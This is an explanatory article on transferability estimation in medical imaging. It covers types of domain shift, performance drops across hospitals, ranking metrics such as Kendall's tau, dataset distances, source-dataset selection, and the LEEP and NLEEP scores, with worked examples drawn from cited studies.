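# Transferability estimation in medical imaging: choosing source data and models for a new hospital or scanner

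## What changes between hospitals, and what an estimate predicts

Transferability estimation means predicting how well a machine-learning model built on one dataset will perform on another, without first adapting the model to the new data and measuring the result. In medical imaging, the two datasets usually come from different hospitals, scanners or patient groups. Most of the methods came from research on ordinary photographs, and researchers started to test them seriously on medical images only around 2023.

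Suppose a hospital has just installed a new MRI scanner and wants software to outline stroke damage on its brain scans. The scanner has produced a few hundred scans. A neuroradiologist has outlined the damage on twenty of them, and the rest are unlabeled. The hospital can choose from four models, each trained by a different research group on that group's own patients. It wants to know which model to use, and also whether that model is accurate enough to use at all, which is a separate and harder question.

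The source data come from the patients on whom a group trained its model, and the target data are the hospital's own scans. Outlining damage is a segmentation task, in which the model labels each pixel as lesion or not. If the hospital only wanted to know whether a scan shows a stroke, the task would be classification, with one answer for the whole image. In both tasks, a neural network first turns the image (or the surroundings of a pixel) into a long list of numbers, called features, and a short final step turns the features into a prediction. Many transferability methods work directly on the features. If target images with and without disease already form separate clusters of feature values, the features are probably useful for the new task.

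The hospital can use a model as it is, which is called direct transfer, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on the hospital's own labelled scans. Fine-tuning often recovers some of the accuracy lost in the move. Twenty scans are not many to learn from, though, and a badly matched source can produce a less accurate model than training on the hospital's data alone. This is called negative transfer, and it can affect some pixels of an image even when the average accuracy improves.

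A hospital could fine-tune every candidate and compare the results, but a fair comparison takes a lot of computation because each network needs its own search for good training settings. *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks* (Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues, 2023) compared ten networks on three medical tasks and tried 75 settings for each, for a total of 2,250 training runs. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 20,000 models to compare 15 source datasets and nine network designs on 11 medical tasks. No hospital will train thousands of models to choose one. A transferability score is a substitute for this comparison that takes little computation, and the hospital can often compute it from a single pass of its images through each candidate.

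### Dice and AUROC

Segmentation studies mostly report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's. If A is the set of pixels in one outline and B the set in the other, then

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A + pixels in B).

An expert who marks 100 pixels and a model that marks 80, with 60 in common, have a Dice score of 120/180, or 0.67. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. The same error lowers the score more on a small lesion. Missing ten pixels of a 1,000-pixel lesion leaves a Dice of 0.995, while missing ten of a 20-pixel lesion leaves 0.67. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai, 2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.74 between lesion volume and Dice across all the models and outside datasets it tested. A hospital whose patients have small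 strokes should therefore expect lower scores from the same software. Expert outlines also vary. The paper cites agreement of about 0.72 between two people tracing the same old stroke, and 0.84 for one person tracing it twice.

The usual measure for classification is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the patients, not on the share of sick patients in the test set or the threshold above which the software raises an alarm.

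### Four kinds of shift

Domain shift is any difference between source and target data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies domain shifts by what changes, using terms that are easy to relate to what happens in hospitals. In the notation used here, X is the image, Y is the label, and Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. For example, P(X | Z) is the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces.

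*Acquisition shift* is a change in P(X | Z), meaning that the same body would give a different image because the scanner, resolution or protocol differs. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on images from five breast screening services in England. The system flagged for recall 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic machine. The two machines imaged different women, so some of the gap may have another cause, but Kelly, Wilson and colleagues attribute the shift to the change of device.

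*Population shift* is a change in P(Z), for instance in age, sex or genetics. In theory it is the mildest of the four. If the link between image and label stays the same, a good model remains valid as long as the source data covered the kinds of patient seen at the target. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that transfer learning often works under covariate shift, the wider category in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The dental study *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) is consistent with this. Its two clinics used the same X-ray system and differed only in their patients, and the performance gap between them was very small.

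The proviso about coverage matters a great deal, however. Truzman and colleagues trained one model on ATLAS, a pool of 655 stroke patients from 33 research cohorts, and another on 204 patients from a Cambridge panel with larger lesions on average (many of them from tumours). The ATLAS model reached a Dice of 0.73 on the Cambridge scans, but the Cambridge model reached only 0.50 on ATLAS. When the researchers used a subset of ATLAS that matched Cambridge's spread of lesion sizes, the two directions scored 0.66 and 0.63, so lesion size accounted for nearly all of the asymmetry. A model they trained only on lesions under 5 cubic centimetres scored 0.07 on larger ones.

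*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease. In the chest X-ray data discussed below, 34.2% of films from one hospital and 1.2% of films from another were labeled with pneumonia. If a classifier catches 80% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, about 81 of every 100 patients it flags at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with about 9 at the second. Its AUROC can be the same at both. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score, two of the field's most common measures, change with prevalence, and that a decision rule tuned at one prevalence may fail at another.

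Differences in labelling, which Castro and colleagues call *annotation shift*, are changes in P(Y | X), meaning that two hospitals would label the same image differently. In one of the stroke cases, a model and an expert overlapped with a Dice of 0.30 on a large lesion, mainly because the two datasets followed different conventions on whether to include enlarged ventricles next to the damage. Neither outline is exactly wrong. Castro and colleagues see no clean technical remedy and expect that someone may have to relabel at least part of the data. This is the most difficult kind of shift to handle without labels, since the images can look identical at both hospitals while the right answers differ.

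Real moves between hospitals often combine all of these changes, and it is often hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance. Truzman and colleagues trained a third model on 228 patients with aphasia (loss of language after a stroke), and its median Dice on the other datasets was 0.002. All of these patients had left-sided lesions, but that seems to explain little of the failure, because training on only the left-sided cases from ATLAS lowered Dice by about 0.03. The aphasia patients also had larger lesions and, on several measures, poorer scans, and an expert had outlined their lesions on a different type of MRI image from the one the model received.

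### How much performance drops

Most later papers cite an early demonstration by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana as an external test. The NIH model had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model had an AUROC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. A model trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data and 0.815 in Indiana.

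Performance fell clearly in three of the five comparisons, though people sometimes remember the finding as showing that it always falls. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested in Indiana. The test set there had only 39 pneumonia cases, which left wide uncertainty (0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH model), so those two results are weak evidence either way.

The pooled model's AUROC was 0.931 on the combined data but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital separately. The combined figure is higher because pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking for signs of pneumonia, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixture. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can tell which hospital took a film more than 99.9% of the time. A high AUROC on pooled data can therefore come partly from recognising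 the hospital, which doesn't help at a third hospital.

The largest recent test is more encouraging. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent 41 brain tumour segmentation models to 32 institutions on six continents, 24 of which had contributed no training data. At most sites the models did well against a human benchmark of about 0.83 Dice, and the top-ranked model's median was usually above 0.9. Results were weaker at several sites, and segmentations for some patients were badly wrong even at hospitals that had supplied training data. Errors in the reference outlines might explain part of this. Of the 1,201 patients whose outlines an organiser could inspect, 125 had outlines with major errors, but removing those cases did not significantly change the results.

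How much performance a model loses at a new hospital depends on both the hospital and the model. The abdominal CT classifier in *CT-IDP* (2026) fell from an average AUROC of 0.897 to 0.877 on one outside dataset and to 0.780 on another, probably because the second included a wider range of scanning protocols. *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention* (Crisan and Borza, 2026) tested several versions of a brain tumour model on an outside hospital's scans. The baseline lost about 7 points of Dice on the whole lesion, while a version whose training weighted tissue types by volume lost 14.7. A ranking of models from the source hospital may not hold at the target, which is why the ranking is estimated again there.

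Fine-tuning does not always fully restore a model's performance at a new hospital. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital and rose only to 0.74 after training on local data.

### Scoring a ranking: Kendall's tau

Juodelyte and colleagues state the ranking problem formally. Each candidate model φ has a true performance P(φ, T) on the target data T, which in their setting is its performance after fine-tuning. A transferability method computes a score S(φ, T) without the fine-tuning. The scores can be on any scale, but ranking the candidates by S should give the same order as ranking them by P, which is the reference ranking.

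Kendall's tau measures the match. Take every pair of candidates and check whether the score and the true performance put them in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of pairs. Here are the four stroke models, with invented figures:

| Model | Measured Dice | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 0.74 | 5 | 9 |
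| C | 0.66 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 0.41 | 2 | 2 |

Four models make six pairs. Score X orders every pair correctly except B–C, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Score Y gets only A–B wrong, so its tau is also 0.67. But a hospital that follows score X chooses model A, while one that follows score Y chooses model B and loses 0.04 of Dice, which is the regret.

Weighted tau exists for this reason. In a common version, each pair's weight is the sum of the reciprocals of its two ranks, so the pair in first and second place has weight 1 + 1/2 and the pair in second and third place has weight 1/2 + 1/3. The six weights add up to 6.25. Score X gets (6.25 − 2 × 0.83)/6.25, about 0.73, and score Y gets (6.25 − 2 × 1.5)/6.25, which is 0.52.

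With so few candidates, a high tau can also easily occur by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would reach that level one time in six.

### The best candidate may still be useless

Tau measures only order, so subtracting 0.3 from every Dice score in the table would not change it. Even when the ranking is perfect, the top-ranked candidate may still perform poorly.

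*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, 2026) reports results for 15 candidate models, made by training five network designs on each of three public collections of eye photographs. Their AUROC averaged 0.913 on new images from the collection they were trained on and 0.702 on the other two collections. On a fourth collection, G1020, it ranged from 0.472 to 0.511. A transferability score that ranked the candidates perfectly for G1020 would have a tau of 1 and a regret of zero, but the model it ranked first would still be barely better than chance.

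Something is probably wrong with G1020 itself. Even networks trained on its own images reached only 0.523, and the ratio of optic cup to optic disc, which eye doctors use as a sign of glaucoma, hardly differed between its sick and healthy eyes. But a hospital with unlabelled images could not tell that its data had this problem, and a ranking method would still rank one candidate first.

In the brain tumour test of Zenk and colleagues, by contrast, the leading models performed similarly within any one hospital, and performance varied far more from hospital to hospital. The dental study counts four of its networks as tied. When candidates are this close, a poor tau does almost no harm, and it matters more whether the models suit the hospital's scans at all.

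Judging whether a model is good enough requires a standard from outside the ranking, such as agreement between human experts. Kelly and colleagues required the mammography system's sensitivity and specificity to come within five percentage points of the first human reader's. The threshold also needs checking. When they ran the system silently at two London screening services, its AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, but it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. Resetting the threshold lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Neither tau nor AUROC would have revealed the excess recalls.

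### What each family of methods needs

A hospital's choice of method depends heavily on which data and model outputs it can access. Source hospitals often cannot share patient images, which rules out methods such as the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance, a measure of how far one labelled dataset is from another. A commercial product may return only a probability, which rules out any score that requires the model's features. All seven scores that Chaves and colleagues examined require labels for the target images. Five of them also use the model's features, while the other two, LEEP and NCE, use only its predictions. Label-free methods rely instead on assumptions about the shift, because unlabelled images alone cannot establish how accurate a model is. All the families of methods below require images from the target hospital.

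| Family of methods | Target labels | Source data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | Some methods | Yes, or a summary of it | None, or a separate network for comparing images |
| Scores from features or gradients | Yes | No | Weights |
| Scores from the source model's predictions | Yes | No | Outputs only |
| Label-free ranking | No | Usually not | Outputs; weights for some methods |
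| Label-free accuracy estimates | No | Often some labelled source cases, for calibration | Usually outputs only |
| Small local test | Yes | No | Outputs only |

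## Shortlisting source datasets by similarity, size and variety

A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model can usually choose from many networks pre-trained on source datasets, which range from everyday photographs to chest X-rays, abdominal CT and microscope slides. Scoring every network takes little computation, but some scores are badly wrong when the pool contains unsuitable sources, so it helps to narrow the pool first. The obvious rule is to prefer source data that resemble the target data, which requires a way to measure similarity.

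### Distances between sets of images

The Fréchet distance treats each dataset as a bell curve (a Gaussian) and measures how far one curve has to shift and stretch to become the other. For a single measurement with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

d² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

Suppose pixel intensities have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 on the old scanner, and 130 and 25 on the new one. The distance is √(30² + 5²), or about 30. If the hospital multiplies the old intensities by 1.25 and adds 5, their mean and standard deviation match the new scanner's, and the distance falls to zero. Many imaging pipelines rescale each scan in a similar way before it reaches the network, so a distance between raw intensities can reflect a difference that is absent from the network's input. Two datasets can also have a distance of zero and show different organs, because the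 distance compares only means and standard deviations.

Researchers therefore usually compare features instead of raw pixels. The means become vectors μ, the spreads become covariance matrices Σ, and the formula becomes

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is also the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which CC-FV, a score for segmentation models, applies to features of the same tissue class. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), takes its features from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

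The choice of features matters a lot. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) tested whether different features could tell familiar images from images of a new kind. When the change was from GE to Siemens breast MRI scanners, ImageNet features and features from RadImageNet, a large collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images, both did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.35. Radiomic features, a set of 464 hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture, separated the scanners perfectly. But for a change between two types of brain MRI, ImageNet features did better than radiomic ones (0.91 against 0.76).

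A detectable difference may also be harmless. Konz and colleagues tested whether a trained model did worse on the more distant of two unfamiliar datasets. The radiomic distance correctly predicted the worse result in eight of ten comparisons, as did a version of FID with RadImageNet features, while ordinary FID was correct in six. The ten comparisons reuse only four pairs of datasets, so the evidence is weak.

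### Comparing labels as well as images

None of these distances uses the labels. If one group labels a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia and another labels the same films for the patient's sex, the distance between the two datasets is zero. The Optimal Transport Dataset Distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, introduced, takes the labels into account. It works in three steps:

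1. For each label y, collect the features of all images with that label. This distribution, α_y, stands in for the label itself, so the two datasets need not have any label names in common.
2. Define the cost of matching a source image x with label y to a target image x′ with label y′ as √(‖x − x′‖² + W²(α_y, α_y′)), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two label distributions.
3. Find the way of matching all of the source to all of the target that has the lowest average cost. That cost is the distance.

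In an invented example with one feature, every healthy patient has the value 100 at the source and 110 at the target, and every sick patient has 140 at the source and 150 at the target. The distance between a healthy source patient and a healthy target patient is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and the same is true for two sick patients. If half the patients are sick at both hospitals, the distance between the datasets is also 14.1. If only a quarter are sick at the target, some sick source patients have to be matched to healthy target patients at a distance of 42.4 each, and the distance between the datasets rises to 21.2. A prevalence shift can therefore make a good source look distant, even though the source model would separate sick from healthy patients exactly as well as before.

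Calculating the distance exactly is impractical for large datasets, because in the worst case the computing time grows with roughly the fifth power of their size. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi mostly treat each label's features as a Gaussian, which is much faster and never overestimates the distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further by comparing the datasets along random one-dimensional projections.

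In the original tests, which used handwritten characters, small photographs and text but no medical images, shorter distances were associated with larger gains from transfer. The method also needs labels at both hospitals and, as Juodelyte and colleagues point out, does not account for the network's design and training.

### The part of the error that no distance measures

A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues explains why a small distance can't guarantee good performance. For any classifier in a given family, it states that

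target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

D compares only the images. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the source images and some fraction of the target images, and D is the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. If no classifier does well at both hospitals, λ is large even when the images are similar.

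Suppose two hospitals have identical images but label 20% of them differently because their labelling conventions differ. D is then zero, but λ is at least 0.2, because any yes-or-no classifier must be wrong at one of the hospitals on each disputed case. A model that is perfect at the source has an error of 20% at the target.

The optimal transport distance uses labels but doesn't measure λ either. If the second hospital swapped "sick" and "healthy" on every image, the images would still form the same two groups, so the distance would be zero, while λ would be 1. Fine-tuning would easily fix the swap, but a model transferred directly would be wrong every time. Calculating λ requires labels from the target hospital. D is also hard to obtain, and Alvarez-Melis and Fusi note that such quantities are often impossible to compute in practice.

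### Transfer that works in one direction

The distance between two datasets is by definition the same in both directions, but transfer often works much better one way than the other. In the stroke study described earlier, the ATLAS model did far better on the Cambridge scans than the Cambridge model did on ATLAS. No symmetric distance could have predicted both results. Comparing lesion sizes would have been more useful, because they explained most of the gap.

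Juodelyte and colleagues report a more extreme case in their benchmark, which uses MedMNIST, a collection of small public medical datasets. Of the 14 sources they tried for classifying organs in sagittal (side-view) abdominal CT slices, the best was a set of microscope images of kidney cells, with an AUROC of 0.962. This is less surprising given that all the other sources scored at least 0.944. When the roles were reversed, the CT slices were the worst of the 14 sources for the kidney cells, at 0.765.

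One remedy is a measure that depends on direction, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more common each kind of image is at the target than at the source, and averages this over the target images. The divergence increases a lot when the target has images that the source rarely contains, but only a little when the source has extra variety. For the earlier scanner intensities, it is 0.76 if the target is the narrower distribution (mean 100) and the source is the wider one (mean 130), and 1.18 if they are swapped.

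Godau, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) built a practical tool on this idea in *Beyond Knowledge Silos*. Each hospital passes its images through the same network trained on ImageNet and makes a histogram for each of 512 features. These histograms form a "fingerprint" of the dataset that the hospital can share while keeping its images private. Fingerprints made from only ten images still worked fairly well.

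They developed the tool on 28 medical tasks and tested it on 43 others. It ranked first overall among the measures they compared, ahead of FID and a form of optimal transport. The best of its top three suggestions for pre-training data was typically at about the 88th percentile of the available sources, compared with the 75th for the best of three random picks. But even the better sources often did not help, and pre-training on the tool's first choice improved accuracy on only 41% of the tasks. Trying several suggestions and keeping the best raised this to 75%, though pre-training results also varied more between repeated runs than results from the other kinds of transfer they tested.

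It may not rank first on other target tasks, because the order of the competing measures on one task hardly predicted their order on another. Their stability score was 0.02, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Filtering by image type and shape

Another approach is to use what people already know about the images. Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Most Transferable Tasks for Brain Image Segmentation*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

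1. Keep only the sources with the same modality as the target. In this study that means the same MRI sequence, such as T1, T2 or FLAIR, which are scanner settings that make different tissues bright.
2. Among those, keep the sources whose region of interest (the structure to outline) has the most similar shape, according to the structural similarity index of the label masks. The index is 1 for identical images.
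3. Rank the remaining sources with a transferability score, either H-score or OTCE, both of which use labelled target images.

The evidence for the first step is six comparisons between a source with the same structure on a different sequence and a source with a different structure on the same sequence. The source with the same sequence gave a higher Dice in five comparisons and was 0.001 lower in the sixth. For outlining the part of a tumour that takes up contrast dye, the average Dice was 0.821 from other structures on the same sequence and 0.755 from the same structure on other sequences. However, Li and colleagues froze the first half of the network and retrained only the second half. Freezing the early features probably makes a change of sequence more harmful, so the advantage of matching the sequence might be smaller with full fine-tuning.

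In the second step, the more similar shape gave the better result in 16 of 18 comparisons. This result is less solid than it sounds because the tumour comparisons reuse the same masks on three sequences and rely on similarities that are almost equal (0.987 against 0.984, for example). The similarities are probably so close because most of every mask is empty background.

For the full procedure, they took 16 sources and two targets from one brain tumour collection, which its provider had already split into 22 parts according to institution and information extracted from the images. Both targets were the dye-enhancing part of the tumour, once on T2 scans and once on T1. The two filters cut the 16 sources to four. This table gives the Dice score after fine-tuning from the source that each method ranked first:

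| Target | Best of the 16 | H-score alone | H-score after filtering | OTCE, with or without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 scans | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.703 |
| T1 scans | 0.680 | 0.532 | 0.680 | 0.636 |

On the T1 target, H-score alone picked the second-worst of the 16 sources, and the filters reduced its regret from 0.148 to zero. The filters did not change OTCE's first choice, but they improved its ranking of the other sources. On the T2 target, the shortlist contained the three best sources and the fifth best. H-score picked the fifth best, which was slightly worse than choosing from the shortlist at random would have been on average.

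The rule about matching sequences did not always hold, even in these results. For the T1 target, the eight T1 sources averaged 0.599 and the eight T2 sources averaged 0.605. The results support filtering as a low-effort safeguard against a very bad choice, but two targets from a single collection are too few to establish how strict the filter should be.

### Size, similarity and variety on MedMNIST

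The MedMNIST benchmark is a better test of such rules because its sources differ so much. Juodelyte and colleagues built it to evaluate a new score based on gradients, but the fine-tuning results are useful on their own. They gave each target task only 100 training images per class, which is closer to what a hospital would have than the usual tens of thousands. They compared sources using one network design, ResNet18, and searched for good training settings for each pairing of source and target.

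A larger source was not reliably better. A set of 546 breast ultrasound images was a better source than 13,932 sagittal CT slices on seven of the nine other targets. The gap was largest for pneumonia on chest X-rays, at 0.932 against 0.887. The ultrasound set was better even when the target was the same CT scans sliced in the coronal plane (seen from the front), though only by 0.984 to 0.981. Size is not irrelevant, though, since ImageNet, the largest source in the comparison, was the best on seven of the 11 targets.

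A source dataset that resembles the target does not always transfer best. With a large chest X-ray dataset that includes pneumonia among its labels as the source, the AUROC on the pneumonia task was 0.933, compared with 0.939 for retinal scans and 0.984 for ImageNet. The two X-ray datasets may be less alike than they seem, because the images in the pneumonia task come from children aged one to five.

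An earlier study, *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021), had found a similar result. It compared nine sources on three medical targets and measured distance in two ways, one of them based on human judgements of the images. The correlations between distance and the gain from transfer were 0.24 and −0.11. Neither was statistically significant, and in the first, more distant sources did slightly better, the opposite of what would be expected if similarity helped. Veronika Cheplygina, a co-author of both studies, had suggested in *Cats or CAT scans* (2018) that similarity might not help because the dataset most similar to the target is the target itself, which may add no new information.

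If so, variety should help, and there is some evidence for this. Juodelyte and colleagues pre-trained a network on a mixture of all the MedMNIST datasets except the target. It outperformed pre-training on RadImageNet on seven of 11 targets, although RadImageNet has more than twice as many images. They attribute this to the wider range of image types, but the two sources also differ in their labels and in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. For the CT targets, the mixture also included other slices through the same scans, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still did worse than RadImageNet on two of the three. The mixture had the best result on pneumonia, but its lead over ImageNet was only 0.001.

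### ImageNet or medical images?

At least one medical source beat ImageNet on four of the 11 MedMNIST targets: pneumonia, retinal OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) and two of the three CT tasks. A hospital that always chose ImageNet would still have had a regret of zero on seven targets and less than 0.01 on three. The exception was retinal OCT, where RadImageNet reached 0.969 and ImageNet 0.926. Always choosing RadImageNet would have been riskier, with a regret of 0.08 on photographs of the retina.

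Newer work gives stronger support to medical pre-training, as long as the match is close. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, started from a small ImageNet-trained transformer (a type of neural network) and continued its training on 100,000 images of one medical type, without using labels. After fine-tuning on NIH chest X-rays, Krones tested each version on other NIH patients and on X-rays from Vietnam, Spain and California. These are the average AUROCs for five chest conditions:

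| Extra pre-training after ImageNet | NIH | Hanoi | San Juan | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| Chest CT | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |

Only the chest X-rays clearly helped, and they helped more at the outside hospitals than at NIH. Chest CT shows the same organs but did no better than pictures of the retina, so in this test the type of image mattered more than the part of the body. The brain MRI results agree, and here Krones did not limit retraining to half of the network.

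The source model's training method also made a large difference. When Krones trained the transformer from scratch on labelled chest X-rays, it reached only 0.767 at NIH and 0.655 in Hanoi, well below ImageNet pre-training alone. Training from scratch on the same kind of X-rays without labels gave 0.818 and 0.905. This may partly explain why chest X-rays were such a poor source for pneumonia on MedMNIST.

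*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) concludes that the kind of images used for pretraining matters more than the training objective. It studied chest X-ray models trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one patient. But it included no model pretrained on chest X-rays without labels, the combination that did so well for Krones, so it could only partly compare the two factors.

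Krones also fine-tuned on about 75,000 labelled X-rays, far more than most hospitals have, and tested only chest X-rays as a target. For a hospital with a few hundred labelled images, it makes sense to shortlist sources of the same image type and always include an ImageNet model. On MedMNIST, the ImageNet model was usually the best choice or very close to it.

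## Scoring classification models with labelled target images

A hospital that has labelled some of its images can use them to score the candidates on its shortlist. The procedure is almost the same for every score:

1. Run each candidate once over the labelled target images without changing the model, and store its predictions or its features.
2. Compute a score for each candidate from these numbers and the labels.
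3. Rank the candidates by score, and fine-tune only the top one or the top few.

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports how long scoring and fine-tuning took on a set of aircraft photographs. Fine-tuning one network, including the search for good training settings, took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours. Computing the LogME score took 50 seconds, including 37 seconds to extract the features. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2021) reports that four scores took between 0.2 and 12 seconds each once the features were available. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer one score over another, and a hospital can easily compute several.

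The scores measure different signs of good transfer and need different numbers of labelled images. Most also work for segmentation, where each pixel serves as a labelled example.

### LEEP

Suppose a source model sorts images into two classes, A and B. These might be two kinds of skin lesion, or cats and dogs, with no obvious link to the disease the hospital wants to detect. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score that measures how well the source classes predict the target labels anyway. The name stands for Log Expected Empirical Prediction, and the calculation has four steps:

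1. For each target image x, take the probability θ(x)_z that the source model gives to each source class z.
2. Work out how often each source class goes with each target label. P(y, z) is the sum of θ(x)_z over the images with label y, divided by the number of images n. Dividing this by P(z), the total for that source class, gives P(y | z).
3. Predict the target label by way of the source classes: p(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | z) θ(x)_z.
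4. Take the logarithm of the probability that this gives to each image's true label, and average over the images.

In an example with four images, two from healthy patients (label 0) and two from sick patients (label 1), the outputs for class A add up to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.2. Of that, 1.7 comes from healthy patients, so P(0 | A) is 1.7/2.2, or 0.773. Likewise, P(0 | B) is 0.3/1.8, or 0.167. The probability of the true label for the first image is then 0.9 × 0.773 + 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.712.

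| True label | Source output for A and B | Probability of true label | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.712 | −0.340 |
| 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.652 | −0.428 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.652 | −0.428 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.712 | −0.340 |

The average is −0.384. The highest possible score is zero. A model that gives the same output for every image scores −0.693, because its output contains no information about the label and each true label gets a probability of 0.5.

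LEEP predicts how useful a model will be after some retraining, so, like the optimal transport distance, it doesn't change if labels are swapped. If the source model in the example had A and B the wrong way round, its score would still be −0.384, because step 2 uses the labels to estimate which source class goes with which target label. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the hospital retrains only the final layer, the retrained model will fit the images used to compute the score at least as well as LEEP indicates, provided that the new layer could reproduce the predictions in step 3. This guarantee doesn't extend to new patients.

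The score also depends on how confident the source model is. If the outputs in the example were 0.6 and 0.4 for the healthy patients and 0.4 and 0.6 for the sick ones, the model would still separate the two groups perfectly, but LEEP would drop to −0.654, hardly better than the useless model. With outputs of 1 and 0, it would be zero. Neural networks are often overconfident, which can inflate the score. In an extreme case, an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes might put each of a hospital's 20 scans in a different class with complete confidence. Each class used would then contain only one label, and LEEP would be a perfect zero even if the model had learned nothing useful about the disease.

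LEEP can't score every model, because it requires probabilities over a set of mutually exclusive source classes. Many chest X-ray models instead give a separate probability for each of several diseases, and these don't add up to 1. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) had to leave LEEP out of its comparison for this reason. Models pre-trained without labels have no source classes, so LEEP doesn't apply to them either.

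A LEEP value also means little outside its own target dataset. If only one patient in ten is sick, the useless model scores −0.325, which is better than the useful model's score in the balanced example. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, suggest dividing LEEP by the entropy of the labels (the size of the useless model's score) and adding 1, so that a useless model gets zero. The useful model in the balanced example then gets 0.45. A hospital comparing models on one set of images doesn't need the correction, because it rescales every score in the same way and leaves the ranking unchanged.

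### NLEEP

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for source classes by replacing them with clusters. Its score, NLEEP, first compresses each model's features for the target images with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the compressed features, which gives the probability that each image belongs to each cluster. These probabilities replace θ(x)_z, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for LEEP.

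NLEEP is high when each cluster contains mostly one label. A disease can occupy several clusters, which is useful if it has several typical appearances. Because the clusters come from the target images, the cluster probabilities are probably more realistic than the source model's predictions.

NLEEP works poorly when there are few images per cluster. Li, Jia and colleagues used five clusters for every target class. With two classes and 20 labelled scans, each of the ten clusters would have two scans on average, far too few to estimate its shape. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* that NLEEP sometimes gave no value on medical datasets for similar reasons. Using fewer clusters and keeping more of the features' variation reduced the problem.

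Li and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives. Fine-tuning every candidate for only a few rounds predicted the final ranking poorly. Training just a linear classifier on each model's unchanged features worked about as well as LEEP for models pre-trained as classifiers. The linear classifier also has a practical advantage, because testing it on held-out patients gives an AUROC, which helps a hospital judge whether the features are good enough as well as which ones are best.

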